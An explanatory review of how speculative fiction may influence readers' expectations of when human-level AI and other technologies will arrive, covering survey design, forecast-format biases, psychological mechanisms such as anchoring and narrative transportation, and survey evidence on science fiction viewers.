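# How speculative fiction shapes readers' beliefs about when advanced technology will arrive

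## What a timeline belief is and how a change in it is measured

Speculative fiction is fiction about technology or conditions that do not yet exist. Most of the relevant works are science fiction, in print and on screen, and some place very capable artificial intelligence only a few years after publication. Such works might change readers' expectations about when the technology will actually arrive. To find out, researchers first need a way to measure those expectations.

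A timeline belief is what a person expects about when a technology will arrive, given as a year or as probabilities that it will arrive by certain years. Suppose a reader finishes a novel in which human-level AI exists three years from now, and an interviewer then asks her when such AI will really exist. (Human-level AI means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though each study words it differently.) If she answers 2040, the novel may have influenced her answer, but she might also have said 2040 the week before.

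A novelist does not promise that the events in a novel will happen by a particular date. A dated scenario comes closer to such a promise because it assigns calendar dates to a narrative of future events and presents it as a possible or likely future. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a recent example. A forecast gives only the probability of an event by some date, and anyone can score it once the date has passed.

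The reader also holds opinions about AI that are easy to mistake for a timeline belief. She may doubt that human-level AI will ever exist, dread it, or want governments to forbid it. A frightening novel could leave her more worried and readier to support a ban while her date for its arrival stays at 2040. A study that measured only her worry would not show that her timeline belief was unchanged. Some surveys measure these opinions separately. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), for example, has different questions on date, possibility, threat and bans.

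### Two ways of asking for a date

A belief about when a technology will arrive usually assigns probabilities to a range of years. For example, a reader might think there is a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2080. Plotted by year, these probabilities lie on a rising curve called a cumulative distribution function, which shows the chance that the technology will have arrived by any given year.

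Researchers can ask about only a few points on the curve in a survey, and they can use either of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, they give a probability and ask for the year. In the fixed-years format, they give a year and ask for the probability. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, used both in its questionnaire for AI researchers. One version asked how many years would pass until there was a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of "high-level machine intelligence", and the other asked how likely it was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

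A person with a settled view of how a technology's probability rises over time should give matching answers whether asked for a date or a probability. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers and found that their answers did not match. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The clearest figures are in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents asked when the probability of such machines would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years. Those asked how likely the machines were within 40 years gave a median of 30%, although a consistent answer would have been 50%.

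The gap between the two question formats has persisted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 and randomly assigned them a format. Forecasts reached a 50% chance 17 years ahead in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years ahead in the fixed-years format. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that the fixed-probabilities format shortened researchers' timelines by 57% in a 2019 survey. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*, which gives the effect its name, notes the same pattern among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the effect is not limited to experts.

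The raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski (2024) set out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, show how far apart the two curves run:

| Format | First median answer | Second median answer | Third median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 20 years | 90% in 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% in 10 years | 30% in 20 years | 50% in 40 years |

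Nobody knows which format yields more accurate forecasts, and Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. The bias does little harm in a study of fiction as long as every participant answers in the same format, because it then affects all groups alike. But if someone compares science fiction readers from one survey with the general public from another, and the two surveys used different formats, the difference in format alone could produce a seventeen-year gap.

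The name and definition of the technology can affect answers even more than the question's format. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job. In the 2016 survey, the median probability of this happening within twenty years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ, but they point out that the occupations group had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and that only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

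This is a difficulty for research on fiction because a novel gives readers a picture of human-level AI. If the AI in the novel is a witty voice in a telephone, a reader may afterwards name an earlier year because she is picturing a machine that is easier to build, even if her view of the pace of progress hasn't changed. Researchers can reduce the problem by putting the same definition of human-level AI directly above the question for everyone, and by asking afterwards what kind of machine each person had pictured.

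The way survey respondents enter an answer can change it. An informal test, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, covered about 570 Americans in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. Respondents estimated a probability rather than a date. They said how likely they thought very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would be to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They answered by typing a number, moving a slider or clicking a button for a range, then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again.

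People who answered with buttons gave substantially lower estimates from the start, perhaps because the "below 1%" and "1 to 5%" buttons made small answers seem reasonable. People with sliders changed their answers more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot on a slider twice. People with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed, even though broad ranges should hide small changes. The pollsters call the exercise small and scrappy and did no careful analysis, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the slider effect should also apply to dates, so a researcher counting how many readers "changed their minds" after a novel should expect a higher count with a slider than with a text box.

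### Respondents who answer "never"

Survey researchers usually summarise dates by the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is close to useless here. In Adamczewski's tables for the 2023 survey, a few enormous answers raised the mean for the even-odds question on tasks to 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

Researchers have to decide how to handle the answer "never", which is not a number. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, offered a "never" box and left those who ticked it out of the averages. When asked for the year by which the event had a 50% probability, 4.1% of respondents ticked the box, too few to matter much. For 90% probability, 16.5% did. The published median for the 90% question, 2075, therefore covers only those who named a year. The median for the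 whole group would be later, at the year by which about 60% of those who named a year had placed the event.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues instead kept the answer "never" and entered it as 100,000,000 years, which correctly places people who gave that answer at the far end of the order. But fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers may lose this information. Zhang and colleagues note that the gamma distribution they used always rises to 100% eventually, as if everyone believed the machines were certain to come.

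The share of people who answer "never" depends on the question. Anthis and colleagues, who exclude these people from their published medians, found that 10% of American adults gave this answer when asked how many years away sentient AI was, and 23.8% when asked whether AI could ever be sentient. The second question also offered "not sure", so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

### Designs for detecting a change

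The cheapest design is a one-off survey, in which researchers ask people what they read and when they expect human-level AI, then compare devoted science fiction readers with everyone else. If the readers' dates are a decade earlier, the books may be the reason. But people who already expect AI soon may also seek out books about it, and a job in software could encourage both the reading and the early date. The survey can therefore show that reading is correlated with early dates, but not that it causes them. Its results can also reflect the effect of thirty years of reading, which no experiment can reproduce.

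Repeating a survey every year can show a trend, but *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a group's forecast can change simply because different people answered. Zhang and colleagues went back to participants in the 2016 survey and matched old answers to new ones for 49 of them. The year by which the group gave even odds had moved from 2062 to 2076. However, three years had passed between the two answers, and there was no comparison group to show how events in that time had affected them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, and the combined forecast for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047. A before-and-after study of a novel published in those months could have wrongly attributed that thirteen-year shift to the book.

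A before-and-after test shortens the interval to about an hour, because participants answer, read the story and answer again in one sitting. Little news can reach them in that time, and each reader's second answer is compared with her own first. But asking the first question can affect the second answer. It makes people think, perhaps for the first time, about when the technology will arrive. Some will remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Others will notice the same question before and after the story and conclude that the researcher hopes for a change. Psychologists call such clues demand characteristics. They can lead participants to report the expected change to be obliging, or to resist it to be contrary, whatever they believe.

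The AI Impacts poll offers a small example of why what people say about a text is a poor guide to how it changed their estimates. The pollsters presented eleven arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but one was a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling. They may have been going along with the introduction, or they may have judged it a decent argument about music. Few of them raised their estimate of catastrophe after reading it, and it ranked third from the bottom on that measure. Similarly, asking readers whether a novel "made AI feel closer" does not measure the date they expect it to arrive.

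In a randomized comparison, researchers randomly assign participants to read either the story or a control text. This is called a survey experiment when the reading takes place within a survey. News, mood and the effect of answering twice affect both groups alike, so any remaining difference between the groups comes from the texts, apart from chance. With enough participants, researchers can drop the question asked before the reading, because random assignment will have made the groups similar at the outset. Dropping it removes the clearest clue to the study's purpose, but the study then needs more participants because researchers can no longer subtract each person's starting point.

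The choice of control text determines what the result means. Comparing the AI novel with a story about a sailing voyage measures the combined effect of the novel's subject, plot and date. Comparing it with the same novel reset in 2150 isolates the effect of the date. Comparing it with a factual article that gives the same near date shows whether the story form adds anything. The sailing story is also a weak control because its readers have no reason to suspect that the study is about AI, while the novel's readers have every reason to, so guessing the purpose affects only one group. Randomization does not fix this. It helps to mix the AI question with questions about fusion power and Mars landings, and to ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about.

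Researchers can take all these measurements within minutes of a reader finishing the novel, when the reader may still have its date in mind as a convenient number. A follow-up asks both groups the same question again some weeks later. If the difference between them has gone by then, the story changed readers' immediate answers but hardly changed their beliefs. However, some people don't respond to follow-ups. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents of the 2016 survey, heard from 84 and could use 49 of the responses. If the readers who respond are the ones who enjoyed the book, the estimate will be misleading.

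### A worked example

An experiment might ask two groups when they expect human-level AI, both before and after reading. In the group that reads the story, the median answer moves from 2045 to 2040. In the control group, which reads something else, it moves from 2045 to 2043. Two years of the story group's five-year shift also appear in the control group, so they come from a shared cause, such as answering twice or the day's news. The story accounts for the other three years.

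That is the result with "never" left out. Let each group have nine members, two of whom begin by answering "never", and suppose that the answers are these:

| | Story group, before | Story group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years named | 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2080 | 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050 | 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2080 | 2030, 2035, 2040, 2043, 2050, 2060, 2080 |
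| Answers of "never" | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Median without "never" | 2045 | 2040 | 2045 | 2043 |
| Median with "never" counted | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |

Nobody in the story group named an earlier year than before. Two readers who had expected AI in 2060 and 2080 found the novel absurd and switched to "never", and leaving them out lowered the median of the remaining answers to 2040. When everyone is counted, the median stays at 2050 in both groups and the three-year difference disappears. The story doubled the number of people who think the technology will never come.

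The same error can also make a story seem to push AI further off. If the novel had instead persuaded the two original doubters to name 2090 and 2095, the median without "never" would have risen from 2045 to 2050, even though the novel had convinced two people that AI was coming. A sound report therefore gives both the share of "never" answers and the median for the whole group. The fixed-years format avoids part of the problem because a doubter can answer 0% and stay in the data.

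Another solution is to ask in separate steps whether a technology will arrive and when. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected this way in April and May 2026. The institute has a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance of it happening by 2039,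 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The headline year of 2050 thus leaves out the one-in-five chance that the event does not happen this century. Allowing for that chance gives a probability of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so even odds fall somewhere between those years. These figures are rough because they combine medians from two questions. The wording also meant that experts were predicting their colleagues' agreement rather than the technology itself. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), showed that the Forecasting Research Institute had earlier asked what share of panelists would pick each of three scenarios, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. The institute revised the report, as a reader's update under its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges.

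A typical expert forecast is itself uncertain, with 26 years between its 25% and 75% points. Experts also disagree with one another. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 survey, which pools the questions on tasks and occupations, the middle half of researchers gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%, though some of that spread comes from the question formats. Participants on the forecasting site Metaculus expect AI much sooner. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, as of February 2026 they gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033, though their definition differs from the survey's.

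A shift of a few years is hard to detect when answers are this scattered. Zhang and colleagues tracked 49 researchers whose combined date moved by fourteen years, and even that change was not statistically significant. An experiment meant to detect a three-year shift would need many more than 49 readers.

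## Psychological reasons a story might change an estimate, or leave it alone

Psychologists have no standard theory of how fiction affects beliefs about when technology will arrive. But they have studied how people judge the likelihood of future events, how irrelevant numbers influence estimates, and how stories persuade. This work yields predictions about whether and how someone who has just read a novel about human-level AI might change their estimate of when it will arrive. These predictions are extrapolations, since few of the classic experiments used fiction and hardly any asked for a date.

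### Imagining an event

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Afterwards, students who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than students who had imagined a Ford victory did. They had learned nothing new about either man, and they knew the exercise was hypothetical, as Kitzmann and Mistele note in a textbook chapter, *The Availability Heuristic*.

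Carroll attributed the result to the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. On this account, imagining an event makes it easier to picture later, and so makes it seem more likely. Earlier researchers had supposed that an outcome would seem more likely only after people had explained it by supplying causes. Carroll had some of his students explain the imagined result as well, and their expectations were no different from those of students who had only imagined it.

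A novelist does this picturing for the reader over several hundred pages, so the effect ought to carry over to fiction. Carroll's second experiment, however, gives reason for caution about dates. He asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl, a prestigious postseason game, but the two groups did not differ in the win-loss record they predicted. That record is the experiment's closest equivalent to an arrival date, because it is a number. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, an event can come to seem likelier without a change in the number people attach to it.

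In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the finding to events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them, according to *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, reprint of a 1985 paper). Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

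Sherman and his co-authors tested what happens when an event is hard to imagine. They told students about a disease supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read the description, those who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

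A 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, which Kitzmann and Mistele describe, also supports this. People who had to recall twelve occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six. They had recalled more examples, but the difficulty of finding the last few affected their ratings more than the number of examples did.

A novel that makes human-level AI easy to picture should therefore make it seem more likely. A novel that presents the machine's mind as beyond human understanding could make it seem less likely, particularly to a reader who tries to imagine it and gives up.

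Emotion also affects how plausible people find an imagined event, at least when they picture it repeatedly. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students invent 90 pleasant, unpleasant and neutral encounters with people they knew, all set within the next five years. The next day, the students pictured half of the encounters three times each, then pictured all 90 once more and rated their plausibility from 1 to 5. Unpleasant encounters averaged 2.27 when pictured once that day and 2.77 when pictured four times. Pleasant ones averaged 2.47 and 2.81. Ratings of neutral encounters hardly changed, averaging 2.66 and 2.79.

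The students initially found the emotional encounters less plausible than the neutral ones, so repetition only brought them level. A frightening AI story might similarly seem more plausible each time a reader returns to it, without becoming more plausible than a dull one. The students rated plausibility, not probability, and every encounter had the same five-year limit, so the experiment did not test whether repetition makes an event seem closer in time.

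The strength of the effect probably also depends on what else the reader can call to mind. Hirt and Markman describe the bias from explaining a single outcome as robust, and say the leading explanation for it is availability. In their experiments, participants who explained two different outcomes no longer showed the bias, provided the second outcome was plausible. A reader who has met only one AI future should therefore change their estimate more than a reader who knows a dozen conflicting ones.

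Fiction has more room to shape people's estimates when an event is unfamiliar. *Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2024) uses a 2020 survey about COVID to build a model of how people judge unfamiliar risks. In the model, people recall experiences that resemble the new risk and use them to simulate it. Nobody has lived alongside human-level AI, so the closest thing many people remember may be a film, a concern raised by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. However, the model is about memories of experiences, and whether a film counts as one is an open question.

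### Detail and the conjunction fallacy

A combination of two events can never be more probable than either event alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each one happens. People often judge the combination to be more probable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

The best-known demonstration with future events comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their participants were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in the same year. The average for the suspension alone was 0.14%. For the invasion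 and the suspension together it was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although it should have been lower. (Both are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating.)

The added event, the invasion, works by giving the forecasters a reason for relations to break down, which they could not readily see without it. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people in this position estimate how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, a much higher probability, and then do not lower that estimate enough.

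They tested whether the link mattered with a question about health. Of 115 students, 58% said that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. Another group saw a version in which the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, so it no longer helped explain the heart attack, and only 29% made the error.

A cause raises a reader's estimate most when the reader had not already thought of it. The forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. That increase is smaller than the one for Poland, and Tversky and Kahneman speculate that anyone who thinks about falling consumption already has prices in mind. By the same reasoning, a novel with a surprising but plausible route to human-level AI should shift a reader's estimate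 more than one in which computers just kept getting faster.

All of these events had a deadline, the end of 1983, so the experiment corresponds to one question in the fixed-years format and comes closer than Carroll's to measuring a timeline belief. It implies that people who read a story tracing the steps to human-level AI by 2030 should give 2030 a higher probability than people who consider the bare claim. But the forecasters' estimate was still below half of one percent after more than tripling. A reader whose probability for 2030 goes from 1% to 3% has made the same kind of error, and the year in which she expects even odds may not have changed at all.

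Detail can also lower an estimate. In seven main experiments and six supplementary ones, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people judged an outcome less likely once they learned the probabilities of the separate pathways leading to it. Each pathway is necessarily less probable than the outcome as a whole, and the small numbers seem to lower people's estimates of the outcome. Novelists don't give probabilities for plot events, but a scenario with dated events might include them, which could make its ending seem less likely.

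Gigerenzer (1991) argued that the fallacy and similar errors largely disappear when people estimate a frequency, such as how many cases out of a hundred, rather than the probability of a single event. Surveys almost always ask about a technology's arrival as a single event. If Gigerenzer is right, a researcher could check whether a story's detail had misled its readers by asking them in how many of a hundred possible futures the technology exists by 2040.

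### Anchoring on a date

A novel set in 2030 also gives the reader a number. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) showed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that an arbitrary number can strongly affect an estimate. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

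Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the number they have, adjust it until the answer seems acceptable, and usually stop too soon. High-school students did something similar when they had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result.

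For example, an interviewer asks a reader what year a technology will arrive. She thinks of 2030 because she has just been reading a novel about that year, decides it is too early, and moves later until she reaches a year she can accept. Without the novel, she might have started from a later year and given a later estimate.

A novel's date surely shifts estimates less than the wheel's number did. The wheel's two starting numbers were 55 points apart and produced estimates 20 points apart, or about 36% of the difference. At that rate, two editions of a novel, one set in 2030 and the other in 2150, would leave their readers' estimates 44 years apart. But the wheel's participants knew little about United Nations membership, and they had to compare the wheel's number with the true figure before they answered. A novel's readers don't have to make such a comparison, and those who have followed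 AI for years have other numbers to start from.

Anchoring should produce different experimental results from imagination and detail. A story's date should affect readers' answers whether or not the story includes AI, so a sailing story set in 2030 should also pull answers towards 2030. The effect should be weaker in the fixed-years format, where readers answer with a percentage rather than a year. A date later than a reader's own estimate should make their answer later, so anchoring is the only mechanism by which an exciting and believable AI novel would straightforwardly make the technology seem further away.

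### Absorption in a story

Narrative transportation is the state of being absorbed in a story. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, who introduced the standard questionnaire for it in 2000, proposed that absorbed readers argue less with what they read. The story occupies their attention, mental imagery and feelings, so they have little capacity to object and little wish to interrupt themselves. They may therefore accept claims that they would dispute in an essay.

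In Green and Brock's experiments, people read about a psychiatric patient who murders a young girl in a shopping mall. Readers who reported being more absorbed in the story agreed more with the beliefs it implied, for instance that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. They also circled fewer passages when the researchers asked them to go back and mark any that did not ring true.

The second result fits the proposed mechanism, but neither result establishes it. The researchers mostly did not control how absorbed readers became, and someone who already finds a premise believable may become absorbed more easily. Later surveys that looked for a link between absorption in science fiction and beliefs about technology have the same problem.

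Transportation also doesn't by itself push estimates earlier or later. It should make readers more likely to believe whatever claims a story contains, and most novels about AI contain much more about what the machines are like than about when they will arrive. The year may appear only once, at the head of a chapter. An absorbed reader could finish the book convinced that such machines would deceive their makers, yet have no view on whether 2030 is realistic. She can also still think of the objections she didn't raise while reading, and an interviewer's request for a date may prompt her to do so.

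### Long exposure

The mechanisms described so far could work in an afternoon. According to cultivation theory, years of exposure to a kind of media slowly make its picture of the world seem normal. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out the theory in 1976, using surveys that asked heavy and light television viewers about matters on which television drama and official statistics disagree, such as a person's chance of being caught up in violence. Heavy viewers more often gave the answer that matched television. Later researchers narrowed the theory to particular genres, reasoning that someone who watches mostly crime dramas sees a different picture of the world from someone who watches mostly science fiction.

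Availability is one explanation of how this works, since regular viewers can recall many recent and vivid examples. Riddle tested the idea in 2010 by assigning students to watch violent programmes and varying how often they watched, how recently, and how vivid the violence was. According to Kitzmann and Mistele, estimates of crime and of immorality among the police were higher among students who saw vivid violence most often. Because Riddle assigned the viewing, the experiment is stronger evidence than a survey that viewing itself has an effect, though it covered a far shorter period than the theory concerns.

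Cultivation is hard to apply to dates because science fiction has no typical date for a technology's arrival, whereas crime dramas consistently show crime as common. A lifelong viewer of science fiction has seen an intelligent computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose title gives the date, and others in *Star Trek*, which is set centuries from now. Thirty years of such viewing could make thinking machines feel like a normal part of the future without giving the viewer a consistent idea of when they will arrive. It could even lead her to expect them only in the distant future, alongside starships.

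### Readers who know that the story is invented

A story may do little to change readers' estimates of when a technology will arrive. Readers know that a novelist made the story up, and they may set its contents aside when someone asks about the real world.

In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) tested whether knowing that a story is fiction affects how people read it. In an online experiment, Dutch readers each read one of four short stories, between about 340 and 880 words long. A randomly assigned introduction described the author either as a columnist who always starts from a real event or as a writer who draws on his imagination. The researchers recorded reading time, absorption, liking and memory for events, and 1,742 people provided usable data on every task. The label made no difference to reading time, the four measures of absorption or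 memory. The only clear difference in the ratings was that readers who believed the stories were true found those told in the third person sadder. With so many measures, one such result could easily be due to chance.

The experiment weakens the idea that people read invented stories in a detached way. It doesn't show that readers believe such stories, because Hartung and colleagues never asked what readers believed afterwards. They also concede that the difference between the two introductions may have been too subtle to have an effect. Their stories could well have been true, since they were about everyday matters such as a family photograph, whereas a publisher can't present a novel about 2030 as something that has already happened.

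Hartung and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment on persuasion by Green, Garst, Brock and Chung. Readers scrutinized a text more closely when they believed it was fact, but it persuaded them no more than when they believed it was fiction. This suggests that discounting a story because it is fiction is a weaker obstacle to persuasion than common sense implies.

In earlier experiments, people who thought a text came from a newspaper read it faster and remembered its events better than people who thought it came from a novel. Hartung and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the reader's purpose, since people open a newspaper to find things out. If so, people may read a scenario with dates, charts and footnotes the way they read news, even though it is as invented as a novel.

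People might read science fiction less well than other fiction. In a 2017 experiment that Fenton-Hathaway describes on a medical humanities blog, Chris Gavaler and Dan Johnson gave about 150 people either a realistic or a science fiction version of a passage of roughly 1,000 words. The two versions were nearly identical apart from words for the setting. For example, a door became an airlock and a diner became a space station's mess hall. Readers of the science fiction version thought it less well written and did worse on tests of comprehension and of how well they understood the characters' minds. Gavaler interpreted this to mean that they had expected a simpler story and read it accordingly.

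Gavaler and Johnson later corrected that conclusion. In a 2019 follow-up, they turned a realistic text into science fiction by changing a single word, and found that the qualities of the text mattered more than readers' expectations of the genre. The first experiment had changed the setting throughout, and unfamiliar settings may take more effort to follow. So there is no good evidence that the label "science fiction" makes people read carelessly. Even if it did, the effect on beliefs would be unclear, because careless readers imagine less but also object less.

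### Dates that seem incredible

A near date creates a different problem, since a reader may find a story absorbing and still think its timing absurd. None of the classic experiments tested this, but several results bear on it. Sherman's students lowered their estimates when they could not picture the symptoms, and Hirt and Markman found that a second outcome changed people's judgments only if they thought it plausible. Tversky and Kahneman found that the conjunction fallacy mostly vanishes when the details clash. Their participants judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either half alone. A novel in which robots run every hospital three years from now may contain a similar clash, between its date and what the reader knows about how slowly hospitals change.

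Such a reader can come to see human-level AI as more likely than before but still not expect it soon. She can reject both the technology and the date, like the two readers in the earlier example who switched to "never". Or she can reject 2029 but still use it as the starting point for her own estimate. Much depends on what she expected before reading. Someone who knows that forecasters on Metaculus expect artificial general intelligence by about 2033 will not reject 2029 out of hand, while someone who expects it in 2080 very well might.

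### From a higher probability to an earlier date

Imagining an event and reading details about it make it seem more probable, and cultivation makes it seem more normal. Only anchoring directly changes the year a reader estimates. These effects are easy to confuse because assigning an event a higher probability can mathematically move its estimated date earlier.

Let p be the probability that a technology ever arrives, and let G(t) be the probability that it has arrived by year t if it arrives at all. The probability that it exists by year t is then

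F(t) = p × G(t).

Suppose a reader thinks human-level AI has a 2/3 chance of ever existing and, if it does come, is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2130. She then gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2105, three quarters of the way through that period, because 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. If a novel makes the technology seem more possible and raises her estimate that it will ever exist to 5/6, her 50% date moves fifteen years earlier, to 2090, because 5/6 × 3/5 = 1/2. Her view of when it will arrive, if it does, has not changed, and if asked that question she would give 2080 as the midpoint both before and after reading the novel.

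An experimenter who asked only for the year by which readers think human-level AI is as likely as not to exist couldn't distinguish a reader whom the novel had persuaded that such AI is possible from one who had anchored on the novel's date. Asking separately whether it will arrive and, if so, when would distinguish them, and so would testing an edition of the novel set in 2150. Readers of that edition should still move towards earlier dates if the story works by making human-level AI seem possible, but most should move towards later dates if it works by anchoring.

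## Surveys of people who read and watch science fiction

Surveys have so far dealt mainly with whether people think science fiction's technologies are likely, rather than when they expect them. In these surveys, people who become absorbed in science fiction are somewhat more inclined to believe that some of its technologies will exist one day. It is unclear whether they also expect them sooner than other people do, although the data for a first test have been public since 2023.

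### Mind uploading and terraforming

The most direct evidence on likelihood comes from a survey published in the *Journal of Science Communication* in 2025. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that nobody is close to building: mind uploading, which means transferring a human mind to a computer, and terraforming, which means changing another planet's environment so that people can live there. Both appear in television series. Characters in *Black Mirror* live on as uploaded minds, some happily and some as prisoners, and settlers in *The Expanse* are partway through terraforming Mars, a project that takes centuries.

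Respondents rated how likely people were to develop each technology, on a scale from 0 ("very unlikely") to 3 ("very likely"). The averages were 1.76 for mind uploading and 1.72 for terraforming, a little above the midpoint. The questions had no deadline, so someone who expected terraforming in 2060 and someone who expected it in the year 3000 could both answer "very likely". The ratings therefore roughly measure how probable respondents thought it was that a technology would ever arrive, but not when they expected it.

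The researchers measured three habits, also from 0 to 3. The first was how often people watched science fiction films or television, from less than a few times a month (0) to nearly every day (3). The second was absorption, the average of two answers about how mentally and emotionally immersed people felt while watching. The third was how closely they followed science and technology news.

To separate watching from absorption, the researchers used a mediation model, a set of regressions that splits the total link between viewing and belief into the sum of a direct part and an indirect part. The direct part is the difference in belief between people who watch different amounts but report the same absorption and are alike in age, education, news habits and several other respects. The indirect part is the link through absorption, calculated by multiplying the rise in absorption associated with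 an extra point of viewing by the rise in belief associated with an extra point of absorption.

The table shows how much higher people rated each technology's likelihood for every extra point on each measure.

| One extra point of | Mind uploading | Terraforming |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing, direct part | no clear link | no clear link |
| Absorption | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Viewing, indirect part | 0.06 | 0.11 |
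| Viewing, total | no clear link | 0.08 |
| Following science news | 0.29 | 0.29 |

For terraforming, the published figures imply that absorption rose by about 0.7 for each point of viewing, and 0.7 × 0.16 gives the indirect part of 0.11. The total is only 0.08 because the direct part was slightly negative, though not distinguishable from zero. The indirect part for mind uploading is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.13.

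These differences are small. People who watch science fiction nearly every day score three points higher on viewing than people who rarely watch it, so the model predicts that they will rate the likelihood of terraforming 0.24 points higher. Their average rating would rise by the same amount if about one in four of them chose an answer one step higher.

The absorption measure is also flawed, because the researchers asked about immersion only if people watched science fiction at least a few times a month and gave everyone else a 0. A low score can therefore mean that someone was bored or that they hardly watch science fiction, and some of the apparent effect of absorption may be a difference between viewers and non-viewers. The questions were also about science fiction in general, so a viewer engrossed in alien invasions gets the same score as one engrossed in stories about uploaded minds.

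Following science news had a stronger link with belief than absorption did. Part of the gap arises because absorption scores were more spread out than news scores. A typical difference between respondents (one standard deviation) in following news was still linked to a larger difference in belief, at 0.24 points for both technologies, compared with 0.10 and 0.18 for absorption. Unlike a film, a news report can include a real scientist vouching for the idea. In January 2022, for example, the *New York Times* ran a headline reporting that NASA's retiring top scientist thought people could terraform Mars. But people who already believe in such projects may be more likely to follow news about them.

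The researchers asked separately whether people supported or opposed developing each technology. Frequent viewers were clearly more in favour of developing mind uploading, by 0.31 points per point of viewing on a scale from 0 to 4, but they were not clearly more inclined to think it would happen. Using support as a stand-in for expectation would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion.

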